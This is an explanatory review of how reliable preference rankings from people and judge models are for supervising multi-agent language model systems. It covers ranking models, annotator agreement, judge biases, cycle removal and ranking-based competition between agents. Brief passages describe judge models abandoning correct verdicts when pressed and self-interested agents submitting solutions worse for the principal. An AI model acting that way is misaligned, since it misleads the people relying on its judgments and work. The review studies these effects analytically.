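# How reliable human preference rankings are as supervision for multi-agent language model systems

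## What does it mean to guide several language models by ranking?

A multi-agent language model system puts several language models to work on one task. Each model, with its instructions and tools, is an agent, and the agents may split the task or compete to do all of it. The system needs feedback on which results are good. A test can often provide this for a sum or a computer program, but no formula captures everything that people want from a letter, a design or a holiday plan. Developers therefore often show a person several results and ask only for a ranking of them from best to worst. A ranking of just two results is called a pairwise comparison. The principal is the party whose ranking counts, and may be a person, a group, or a model acting for them.

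Suppose a traveller asks three agents to plan three days in Lisbon. Plan A is cheap and leaves the afternoons free. Plan B costs a little more and has a better hotel. Plan C is six pages long and has something for every hour. The traveller ranks them B, A, C. The ranking includes no scores, so the system cannot tell whether B won easily or narrowly, or whether the traveller would be happy with any of the three. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes the same point about training data, where the preferred answer is only better than the alternatives shown with it, and all of them may be wrong.

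### Why ask for an order and not a score?

Ranking plans avoids a problem with marking them out of 100, which is that people use scales differently. One traveller may give 70 to a plan that another, who likes it just as much, would give 85, and the same traveller may mark more harshly by the tenth plan. A mark can still seem more informative, since a single comparison yields only one bit of information.

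Evidence also suggests that people find comparing easier than scoring. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, with 100 people in each. The tasks ranged from estimating the area of a circle to judging advertising taglines. Some participants gave each item a number, and others picked the larger or better of two items. The researchers then turned the numbers into orderings to compare the two groups. Direct comparison did better in all seven tasks and took less time. For distances between cities, 17 percent of the direct comparisons were wrong, against 46 percent of those derived from scores. If people compared two things by first scoring each in their heads, the orderings built from scores should have been about as good. They were worse, so comparing seems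 to be a different mental act from scoring.

Because each comparison carries so little information, Shah and colleagues conclude that comparing is better than rating only where its error is low enough, and they advise trying both methods first on a few items with known answers. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) notes that ratings are easier to collect in bulk, though the best items tend to pile up at the maximum score, where the ratings no longer separate them. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) shows theoretically that a scale with a few steps needs many more answers than comparisons do to produce a fine-grained order, even if the raters make no random errors. Choosing among three decent plans requires this kind of fine-grained order.

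### Three uses of the same ranking

The simplest way to use the ranking "B, A, C" is to book plan B and discard the others. This doesn't change the agents, so a mistaken ranking leads to only one mediocre holiday.

The ranking can also go back to the agents as a reward, after which they submit again and the principal ranks again. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *ALIGN*. The top submission earns +1 and the bottom one −1, and the principal also picks the final answer. The models are not retrained, but each agent's probability of submitting each of its candidate answers changes from round to round, so an error in an early ranking affects what the principal sees later.

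Finally, rankings can serve as training data. In *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) collect pairs of complete runs by a team of agents. An annotator (anyone whose job is to compare outputs) marks the better run in each pair, and training on these pairs changes the agents' weights. An error in the rankings can therefore affect the agents' behaviour on tasks that no one ranked, so an error rate that is tolerable in a one-off choice may be harmful in training.

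In all three uses, the principal is often a judge model, a language model that ranks outputs in a person's place, partly because human preference data is expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract for such data at around $500,000, and many new teams use model feedback instead. In the system of Zhu and colleagues, the principal is a language model whose prompt describes what the user wants. The traveller in Lisbon might likewise write two sentences about budget and pace and never read plans A and C. The judge's ranking could then misrepresent the traveller's wishes, even before any agent reacts to it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that model feedback scales well, but that its main weakness is that it may pass on the judge's own biases.

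Evidence is also mixed on whether judge models, like people, compare answers better than they score them. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, found their comparisons 7 to 10 points more accurate than their scores in reinforcement-learning tasks. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports the opposite for answers with distracting features, which swayed pairwise choices but left absolute scores steady. The case for asking for rankings is stronger when the judges are people.

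### From hidden scores to a ranking

To learn from rankings, one needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is that each output has a hidden score and that the principal's answer is a noisy reflection of it. The Bradley-Terry model says this for two outputs. If outputs *i* and *j* have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the chance that the principal prefers *i* is

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

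Only the difference between the scores matters. If plan B has a score of 2, plan A a score of 1 and plan C a score of 0, the chance that the traveller prefers B to A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 percent. The chance that the traveller prefers B to C, where the difference is 2, is about 88 percent. Adding 50 to every score would change neither figure.

The Plackett-Luce model extends this to longer rankings. In the form that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback*, use, the probability of a ranking σ of *K* outputs is

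$$P(\sigma)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{\,r_{\sigma(k)}/\tau}}{\sum_{m=k}^{K}e^{\,r_{\sigma(m)}/\tau}}$$

where σ(*k*) is the output in place *k*. The formula describes a series of draws. The principal fills first place from all the outputs, with higher scores more likely to win, then fills second place from those that remain, and so on. The number τ is the temperature, and it sets how random the draws are.

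At a temperature of 1, plan B takes first place with probability e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰), about 67 percent. Plan A then beats plan C with probability 73 percent. Multiplying the two gives 49 percent, so the traveller returns the correct order slightly less than half the time. The completely reversed order, C, A, B, turns up about once in 40 attempts. Other temperatures give quite different principals:

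| Temperature | Plan B in first place | Full order B, A, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 76% |
| 1 | 67% | 49% |
| 2 | 51% | 32% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the higher score always wins. As it grows very large, all six possible orders become equally likely.

A low temperature makes rankings more consistent, but it removes information about how far apart the options are. At a temperature of 1, a learner who sees B beat A in 73 of 100 comparisons can infer that the gap between them is about 1. Near zero, B beats A every time, whether the gap is tiny or enormous, so the learner can infer only their order.

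### How comparisons become a reward model

Developers train a reward model on comparisons so that it can give any output a numerical score. They usually start from a language model and add a small final layer that produces one number. The traveller's ranking supplies three training pairs: B over A, B over C, and A over C. For each pair, the reward model scores both plans, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference into a probability that the preferred plan wins. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model scores B half a point above A, the loss is 0.47; if it scores B half a point below A, the loss is 0.97. Training reduces the loss by pushing B's score up and A's down. After enough pairs, the model can score plans that nobody has compared. Developers then train the agents to produce high-scoring outputs, usually with a penalty for moving too far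 from the model they started with. For a team that works over several turns, Liu, Li and colleagues add up the scores of all the turns and compare the totals. They also test a method that skips the reward model and adjusts the agents directly from the pairs.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading the resulting score as a measurement. The score has no natural zero, and it reflects whatever the annotators responded to in the outputs they happened to see. Annotators sometimes also mark how strongly they prefer an answer, for instance on an eight-step scale, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this to a plain win or loss before training.

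### Noise, inconsistency and bias

Rankings go wrong in several ways, and the remedies differ.

Noise is random error, so the same principal might rank the same outputs differently next time. The traveller answers "B, A, C" on Monday and "A, B, C" on Tuesday because A and B are about equally good. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) traces such variation to subjective criteria, to people weighting those criteria differently, and to differences too small to perceive. Collecting more rankings helps because random errors tend to cancel, but this assumes that people have a preference to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, identical content received ratings across the entire scale, and suggests that people may have no real preference about routine text. In that case,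 averaging would produce a precise figure without measuring a real preference.

Answers are inconsistent when no single ordering fits them all. For example, if the traveller sees the plans two at a time, B might beat A on the hotel, A might beat C on price, and C might beat B because it includes a day at the coast. No ordering of the three plans fits these answers. This kind of cycle can appear only in separate comparisons, because ranking all three plans at once forces the traveller to put them in order. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent a stable cycle either, since it gives each plan one score. Here each plan has one win and one loss, so the model gives all three the same score, which doesn't reflect the traveller's definite reasons for each choice.

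Bias is error in a constant direction. If the traveller mistakes length for care, plan C will come first every day, and collecting more rankings will only make the mistake look more certain. A reward model trained on those rankings will score long plans highly. Lambert lists preferences for wordiness, flattery and certain formatting among the known biases in preference data. How much damage a bias does depends on what triggers it. A judge that favours whichever plan it sees first is also biased, but shuffling the plans turns that bias into noise, and Yu proves that this noise leaves the average training update unchanged in his method. Shuffling doesn't correct a bias towards length, because a plan is just as long wherever it appears in the order.

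### What several agents add

Rankings are harder to use with a team than with a single model, partly because the result may be joint. Suppose one agent books the flights, another books the hotel, and a third plans the days. The traveller compares two complete trips and prefers the second. The comparison doesn't show which agent deserves the credit, and working that out is the problem of credit assignment. The number of possible results also grows quickly. With ten options for each agent, there are 1,000 possible trips and 499,500 pairs of trips, and the traveller will compare only a handful of those pairs. Liu, Li and colleagues describe this thin coverage as a central difficulty and add that few standard preference datasets exist for teams.

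The traveller, as the principal, also can't see much of the agents' work and can rank only what they write. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) borrow the ideas of hidden information and hidden action from economics. Hidden information is what an agent knows and the principal doesn't. Hidden action is what an agent does or fails to do without the principal seeing, such as checking the museum's opening hours.

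Competing agents can also behave strategically. A single model trained on biased rankings will drift towards the bias too, but with several agents, the reward for each plan depends on what the others submit, and one agent can move up only if another moves down. Such situations are usually analysed using the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Suppose the traveller ranks plans by length alone, and all three agents write up to the page limit. An agent that cut its plan to one clear page would drop to last place, so none of them has a reason to do it. The agents are in equilibrium, but the traveller gets three bloated plans, so a stable outcome is not necessarily good for the principal.

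While equilibrium describes where the agents might settle, regret measures how well one of them has learned along the way. An agent's regret is the difference between the reward it would have earned from the best single fixed choice and the reward it actually earned. Suppose an agent plans ten trips, switching between cheap and comfortable plans, and earns 2 points in total from its rankings. The best fixed choice was to submit a cheap plan every time, which would have earned 6 points against the same rival plans. The agent's regret is 4, or 0.4 per trip. Researchers usually ask whether this average shrinks towards zero over time. In the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, regret is calculated from the agent's own reward, so an agent can reach zero average regret by perfectly satisfying a biased ranking.

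## How reliable are rankings from people and from the models that stand in for them?

Researchers test a ranking by asking a second person to rank the same outputs, asking the same person again later, or comparing it with a correct answer where one exists. A ranking can pass one of these tests and fail another. Nearly all these measurements are of single answers by single models. A traveller comparing two complete trips, each put together by three agents, has more to read and weigh, so people may well agree less about team results.

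### How often do two people agree?

Agreement depends heavily on the task. In the validation study for *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments, and two people agreed in 56 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people on Prolific, a paid-study platform, to pick the better of two chatbot replies from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons. Their choices matched the existing labels 56 percent of the time. Wu cites a figure of 63 percent for how often the researchers behind the collection agreed with their own annotators.

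People seem to agree more when the criteria are well defined. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared 100 pairs on four set criteria. All three chose the same label for 70 pairs, and each chose a different label for only 5. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was between 0.67 and 0.77 for any two of the annotators.

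Annotators sometimes disagree only about whether to call a tie. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), annotators compared research ideas and gave the same verdict in 44 percent of cases, while they preferred opposite ideas in 10 percent. In the rest, one annotator had a preference and the other saw a tie. Without a tie option, annotators would have to pick a winner in these close pairs, and some of their choices would be close to random.

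Annotators also sometimes agree almost perfectly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 answers, and the average correlation between two annotators' ratings was 0.967. However, they gave scores rather than comparing answers, and people can agree closely about which answers are good and which are terrible but still disagree about which of two decent ones is better.

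OpenAI's early work on summarising texts (2020) and following instructions (2022) found agreement of about 73 percent. That figure is now mainly of historical interest, but it is a good example of what agreement implies.

### What does agreement imply about accuracy?

Suppose two annotators are each right with probability *a* and make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

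$$P(\text{agree})=a^2+(1-a)^2$$

If both do better than chance, the solution is

$$a=\frac{1+\sqrt{2P(\text{agree})-1}}{2}$$

With 73 percent agreement, *a* is about 0.84. Each annotator is therefore right more often than the two of them agree, because either one's error is enough to cause a disagreement. Asking three annotators and taking the majority does better still:

| Two annotators agree | Each is right | Majority of three is right |
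|---|---|---|
| 56% | 67% | 75% |
| 63% | 75% | 85% |
| 73% | 84% | 93% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

Comparisons with known answers give similar numbers. Shah and colleagues found a 17 percent error rate for city distances. At that rate, two people would agree about 72 percent of the time if their errors were independent.

The calculation also assumes that all pairs are equally hard, which is rarely true. Suppose that everyone gets 46 percent of pairs right and guesses at random on the rest. Two annotators would again agree 73 percent of the time, but each would be right only 73 percent of the time. With independent errors, 84 percent is the highest average accuracy that 73 percent agreement allows.

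A shared bias does more damage. Suppose both annotators mistake length for care and each picks the longer travel plan 84 percent of the time, but the longer plan is worse in 40 percent of pairs. The two still agree on 73 percent of pairs, as before, so the agreement rate can't distinguish them from the accurate annotators. But each is now right on only 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.16, or about 57 percent of pairs. A majority vote of three such annotators reaches just 59 percent, because the extra votes mostly go to the wrong plan when the longer one is worse.

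### Would the same person choose the same answer again?

Two people may disagree because they want different things. Asking one person twice removes that explanation. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. The researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 cases, or 68 percent. The rate was 74 percent when the first preference had been strong and 59 percent when it had been slight.

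The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 79 percent. If the true rate is 68 percent, and ignoring ties, a person picks the reply they usually prefer about 80 percent of the time. Even a model that always predicted the person's usual preference would then be wrong about one answer in five.

Scores show the same instability. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examines pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated from 0 to 100. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of 683 pairs from PRISM and in 36 percent of 673 pairs from PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings for prompts. One annotator rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100, and that of a reworded version of the same request at 0.

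These inconsistencies don't cancel out, because the less consistent annotators in PluriHarms rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. Treating the inconsistency as noise and averaging over it would therefore give a more permissive result.

Product users may take even less care than paid annotators. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) model a careless user as someone who sometimes answers at random.

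Asking people to confirm or explain their choices doesn't catch many errors either. After each choice in Wu's experiment, a new page showed the chosen reply and asked for a justification. Four times per participant, the page secretly showed the rejected reply instead. Participants noticed only 9 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none. One participant chose a reply explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected reply, which described Lucifer as a planet. The page showed only one reply, so participants had to remember the one they had chosen to notice a swap. A confident explanation is therefore poor evidence that someone chose carefully, though the result doesn't show that the first choices were wrong.

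### What biases people's choices?

Order can influence people without their noticing. Wu describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none mentioned position as a reason. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which fake references and rich formatting in written answers swayed both people and judge models. It also cites evidence that judge models favour long answers more than people do.

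People are not always swayed by a feature that looks attractive, though. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also compares replies that drew on stored information about the user with replies that didn't. With ordinary instructions, users preferred the personalised reply in 39 percent of cases and the plain one in 42 percent. When the model was told to personalise wherever possible, the figures were 35 and 49 percent, apparently because users found constant references to their interests more annoying than flattering.

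### How well do judge models match people?

The best judge models are now very accurate when there is a correct answer. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models released up to March 2026. One test was JudgeBench, which has 350 comparisons in areas such as mathematics and coding, each labeled with the correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly about 96 percent of the time, and the weakest judges about 65 percent.

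Another test was MT-Bench, where the labels are experts' preferences between chatbot replies. Excluding ties, each of the 21 judges matched between 79 and 85 percent of these labels. Noise in the labels may be one reason such different models scored so similarly. If the experts were right 84 percent of the time, a perfect judge would match only 84 percent of their labels.

Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement overstates how good judges are. The best judge on MT-Bench has 85 percent agreement but a kappa of 0.51. Part of this gap probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out. With two equally common verdicts, 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. They also warn about moving judges between tasks, and this concern is harder to dismiss. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so a good result on one kind of task is weak evidence of how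 a judge will do on another.

On open-ended tasks, how often judge models agree with people varies a lot. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a judge model matched the majority of three human votes on 81 percent of 400 pairs of replies in dementia-care conversations. For persuasive arguments, *STATe-of-Thoughts* reports that the judge matched the majority 72 percent of the time, although two people agreed only 56 percent of the time. This doesn't prove that the judge was more reliable than a person, because it was compared with a majority vote, which is less noisy than a single vote.

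The match is much weaker when the judge has to predict what one particular person wants. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the judge model predicted the user's choice just 60 percent of the time, even though it could read stored information about the user and was tested only on 291 pairs where the user had a strong preference. Ready-made reward models averaged 59 percent. Both chose the personalised reply far more often than the users did. A model trained on other users' choices in the same task reached 73 percent. These results suggest that a judge given two sentences about the traveller's budget and pace may not reliably predict which options the traveller would prefer.

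Judge models also agree with each other more often than people agree with each other. *TaP* (2025), which covers 300 pairs of chatbot replies, reports agreement above 90 percent between judge models, well above the level among human annotators. For the research ideas in *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two judge models agreed with each other 82 percent of the time, but each agreed with the human annotators only about 64 percent of the time. Two judge models may have learned the same biases from similar text, so their agreement is no better evidence of accuracy than agreement between two people who both like long answers.

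### Order, style and pressure

Judge models were known for changing their verdict when two answers swapped places. Lukassen and colleagues ran the same bias tests on judge models from 2024 and 2026, and found that the 2026 models rarely do this. To separate bias from noise, they sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed after the swap. If 10 percent of verdicts change after a swap and 3 percent change on repetition, bias accounts for 7 percentage points.

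Order bias still occurs in some cases. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 cases in which swapping the order of two text summaries changed the verdict of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these cases and whichever came first in only one. But Norman and colleagues measured a small order bias in the same model on MT-Bench, about 4 points away from an even split. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

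Repeating the same question will not reveal position bias. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable but favoured one position by 19 and 12.5 points. Asking with the answers in both orders works better. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that, for four judges on JudgeBench, verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped were correct 60 to 69 percent of the time, depending on the judge, while those that changed were correct 47 to 51 percent of the time, which is about chance. Discarding the unstable verdicts therefore loses very little information, though many of the stable ones are still wrong.

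An answer's style can affect rankings more than answer order does. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. These models cost about one thirty-seventh as much as a 2026 judge model, which makes them attractive to anyone who needs millions of rankings. When the better of two answers was cheerful, sad, angry or fearful in tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 percent. Several also favored an answer when the prompt claimed that most people preferred it or that a famous model had written it. The 2026 judge models were less biased overall, but the same prompts tended to mislead both kinds of model.

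Length bias now seems to be a smaller problem for general-purpose judges. Across the 21 models Norman and colleagues tested, the correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict was below 0.011, although they used only one set of judging instructions. Judge models may also prefer their own outputs, as earlier work cited by Lukassen and colleagues found. This would be a problem for a team in which the judge and one of the agents are the same model.

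Wu tested how stable judge models' verdicts are. When the experimenter calmly told the models they had made a choice they hadn't made, nine of 15 corrected the error almost every time. When the experimenter instead pushed them to change a choice, most did. The median rate of change was 91 percent among the 13 models with clean data for this test.

### Cycles, and how PGED removes them

Pairwise verdicts from a judge model can also form cycles, like the traveller's verdicts on the three plans. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, had GPT-4o compare ten answers to each problem in a set. At least one cycle appeared for 64 percent of the programming problems and 38 percent of the mathematics problems. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports contradictions in only 2 percent of groups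 of three texts for one set of GPT-4o verdicts. The tasks differ, but the results are closer than they look because the first study's figures are shares of problems and the second's is a share of groups of three. Ten answers contain 120 groups of three, so a rate of 2 percent would produce two or three cycles per problem on average.

Many cycles seem to come from comparing systems of similar quality. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4-Turbo generally produced more cycles in such comparisons. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced more than GPT-4-Turbo however much the systems differed in quality. These judges are all from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But a judge that produces few cycles isn't necessarily accurate. For example, a judge that always chose the longer text would never produce one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the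 Judgment Distribution* reports that asking the judge to reason before its verdict made it more accurate but also produced more contradictions.

In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove preference cycles by combining several judges. Their method, Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoise (PGED), treats each output as a point and each preference as an arrow from the preferred output to the other.

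Suppose five judges compare the Lisbon plans. All five prefer B to A, four prefer A to C, and three prefer C to B. PGED adds up the votes, giving net weights of 5 for the arrow from B to A, 3 for the arrow from A to C, and 1 for the arrow from C to B. These arrows form a cycle. PGED removes the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose removal breaks every cycle, which here is just the arrow from C to B. It then ranks each plan by how many others one can reach from it by following the remaining arrows. B reaches two plans, A reaches one and C reaches none, so the ranking is B, A, C. With many outputs, finding the best set of arrows to remove can take too long, so the researchers use a fast approximation.

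In the 2024 version, the researchers tested the method on ten candidate answers per question, all written by a model called Qwen2-72B. Three much smaller judge models compared the candidates, and the table gives the average score of the selected answers on five benchmarks:

| How the answer was selected | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best of the three small judges alone | 52.7 |
| Qwen2-72B as the only judge | 53.1 |
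| Majority voting by the three small judges | 53.7 |
| Combined graph, cycles left in | 54.9 |
| Combined graph, cycles removed (PGED) | 56.1 |

So combining the judges brought about two-thirds of the gain over the best small judge, and removing the cycles brought the rest.

The researchers also prove that PGED recovers the true order with high probability if each judge reverses any true preference less than half the time. The chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the number of judges grows. But the proof assumes the judges make their errors independently. If all five judges like long plans, they will put the six-page plan C first, and there will be no cycle to remove. PGED also treats every cycle as a mistake, so if the traveller really does prefer C to B because of the day at the coast, it deletes a real preference.

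### Does it help to combine judges in other ways?

In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to combine scores from ten judges, each of which rated one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. The model had to predict simulated preferences, which came from a large language model that scored 2,000 answers while playing one of 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. The trained model explained 58 percent of the variation in these scores, compared with 50 percent for a plain average of the judges and 35 percent for the best single judge.

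The researchers then added errors to the simulated preferences used for training. Random errors did fairly little harm, and the combination still explained over half of the variation when 30 percent of the characters were unreliable. Performance fell more when characters consistently scored too high or too low, or avoided the ends of the scale. This fits the distinction between noise and bias. However, the study used scores and no human preferences, so it shows only how well the system can imitate another model's role-play.

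A simpler approach is to keep only the verdicts on which all judges agree. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) tests this approach on corrections of grammatical errors. Four people compared 50 pairs on which three judge models had been unanimous and 50 on which they had split. Where the people reached a consensus, it matched 77 percent of the unanimous verdicts and 58 percent of the split ones. Unanimity is therefore a useful filter, but it still lets through some verdicts that contradict the human consensus.

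### Do judge models rank whole systems as people do?

Random errors on single pairs matter less when the aim is to find which of two systems is better overall. Suppose people prefer system X to system Y in 60 percent of comparisons, and a judge model reverses one verdict in five at random. X still wins 56 percent of the judge's comparisons (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4), so it comes out ahead with enough comparisons. But if the judge is biased toward Y's writing style, Y can come out ahead however many comparisons the judge makes.

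In *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024) compared verdicts by GPT-3.5, Claude 3 and GPT-4 with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the replies of two models. For each system, they calculated the range of positions it might hold in the ranking, given the uncertainty in the data. Ranges based only on a judge model's verdicts were often inconsistent with human preferences. These judges are now old, but newer judges can also be biased towards one system.

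Chatzi and colleagues correct for this with a small number of human comparisons. For example, a judge model might prefer system X in 60 percent of a large set of comparisons. On a smaller set that people have also judged, the judge prefers X in 62 percent of cases and people prefer it in 55 percent. The judge overrates X by about 7 points, so the corrected estimate is 53 percent. The full method also adjusts how much weight the judge's verdicts get and calculates how uncertain the correction is. With enough human comparisons, the resulting ranges include the true human ranking with a probability the user chooses, even if the judge is poor. The correction moves the ranking towards what people chose, so any bias in their choices remains.

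## What happens when agents compete for a high rank?

ALIGN, a system by Zhu and colleagues, is a simple case of competition for rank because it returns each ranking to the agents as a reward. Its guarantees build on the theory of delegation, in which a principal asks self-interested agents to find a solution. In its experiments, the principal and all the agents are language models.

### How ALIGN works

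Each agent first produces a set of candidate answers to a problem. In the experiments it does this with a tree search, which tries different next steps and builds complete solutions from them. The agents then compete over several rounds:

1. Each agent draws one of its candidates at random, using its current probabilities, and submits it.
2. The principal ranks the submissions.
3. Each agent receives a reward for its rank, from +1 for first place to −1 for last, multiplied by its own confidence in the answer.
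4. Each agent shifts probability towards the candidates with the higher total reward.

The fourth step uses a rule called exponential weights. After *t* rounds, the probability that agent *i* submits candidate *a* is

$$\pi_i^{t+1}(a)=\frac{\exp\left(\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t}U_i(a,a_{-i}^{s})\right)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\left(\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t}U_i(a',a_{-i}^{s})\right)}$$

Here $U_i(a,a_{-i}^{s})$ is the reward for candidate *a* against the answers the rivals submitted in round *s*. The learning rate η controls how quickly the probabilities change.

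The paper gives two versions of this update. In the proofs, each candidate gets the reward it would have earned if the agent had submitted it. The pseudocode instead applies the submitted answer's rank to every candidate. The example below follows the proofs.

### Twenty rounds with different principals

Suppose an agent has two candidate answers to a mathematics problem. One is right but terse, and the agent's confidence in it is 0.6. The other is wrong but polished, and the agent's confidence in it is 0.4. At first, the agent is equally likely to submit either. The learning rate is 0.1 and there are 20 rounds, as in the experiments. The rivals' answers always rank between these two, so one candidate would come first and the other last.

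If the principal ranks correctly, the right answer earns 0.6 per round and the wrong one loses 0.4, so the gap between their totals grows by 1 per round. After 20 rounds the gap is 20, and multiplying it by a rate of 0.1 gives an exponent of 2. The agent now submits the right answer with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 88 percent.

If the principal always prefers polish, the wrong answer gains 0.4 per round and the right one loses 0.6. The gap again grows by 1 per round, so the agent ends up submitting the wrong answer 88 percent of the time. This happens even if the agent starts out 99 percent sure of the right answer, because the two confidences add up to 1 and the gap grows at the same speed.

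Random errors do less damage. If the principal reverses a quarter of its rankings at random, the average gap grows by only 0.5 per round, and the right answer reaches about 73 percent, calculated from average rewards. Individual runs mostly end between 65 and 80 percent, and the wrong answer finishes ahead in about one run in 250. More rounds make up for random errors, and after 40 rounds the right answer would reach 88 percent.

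But this only works if the principal makes fresh errors each round. A judge model may give the same mistaken verdict every time it sees the same two answers. Suppose it gets a quarter of problems wrong in this way. On those problems, every round pushes the agent further towards the wrong answer:

| Principal | Right answer after 20 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always ranks correctly | 88% | over 99.9% |
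| Reverses a quarter of rankings, at random each round | 73% | 99% |
| Reverses the ranking on a quarter of problems, in every round | 69% | 75% |
| Always prefers the polished answer | 12% | under 0.1% |

The third row averages over many problems. Within each problem the errors behave like a bias, even though they may look random across problems, so extra rounds can't bring the average above 75 percent.

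The pseudocode version would give very different results. If the agent submits the right answer and comes first, both candidates gain, and the right one gains 0.2 more. If it submits the wrong answer and comes last, both lose, and the right one loses 0.2 more. If both answers start out equally likely, the right one is therefore as likely to lose probability as to gain it, even with a perfect principal. After 20 rounds its probability would still be between 40 and 60 percent.

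### Why should competition help the principal?

The theory starts with a single agent. Suppose it has found several Lisbon plans and earns a commission on some of them. The traveller sees only the plan the agent proposes and can't offer a bonus for a better one, but can announce in advance which plans are acceptable. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, proved that a well-chosen acceptance rule gives the principal (here, the traveller) on average at least half the value of searching all the solutions directly. To set the rule, the principal needs to know how good the agent's solutions tend to be.

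*Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) showed that competition can remove the need for that knowledge. Suppose one agent has plans worth 9, 7 and 4 to the traveller and earns most from the plan worth 4. A rival's best plan is worth 6. If the agents know each other's plans, the first agent must submit the plan worth 7 or the one worth 9 to win. The traveller always gets a plan at least as good as the second-best agent's best plan.

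That guarantee is strong when the agents are about equally good. If three agents have ten plans each, with the plans' values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the traveller loses at most about 0.07 on average compared with choosing from all 30 plans. But if one agent is much better than the others, even its worst plan may win, so it has little reason to submit a better one.

Agents often don't know what their rivals have found, so they must weigh the chance of winning against the gain from winning, like bidders in a sealed auction who bid less than an item is worth to them. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that if the agents' interests are directly opposed to the principal's, all of them may submit their worst solutions for the principal. With three agents and 100 solutions each, the loss can be at least 0.91 on a scale of 0 to 1. If the agents' interests are unrelated to the principal's, there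 is an approximate equilibrium in which they all submit the principal's favourite. Hajiaghayi and colleagues leave open the case where interests partly agree, which ALIGN addresses.

These results assume that the principal can identify the best submission. Hajiaghayi and colleagues point out that even breaking ties at random can weaken competition, because an agent may settle for a poor solution that still has some chance of winning. Their model doesn't include noisy rankings, but noise should have a similar effect.

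Suppose the first agent earns 2 if the traveller books the plan worth 7, and 10 if the traveller books the plan worth 4. The rival submits its plan worth 6. With accurate rankings, the first agent submits the plan worth 7, because the plan worth 4 would lose to the rival's. Now suppose the principal reverses a quarter of comparisons at random. The first agent then earns 1.5 on average by submitting the plan worth 7 (0.75 × 2) and 2.5 by submitting the plan worth 4 (0.25 × 10). It therefore switches, and the traveller's average value falls from 7 to 5.5 (0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 4).

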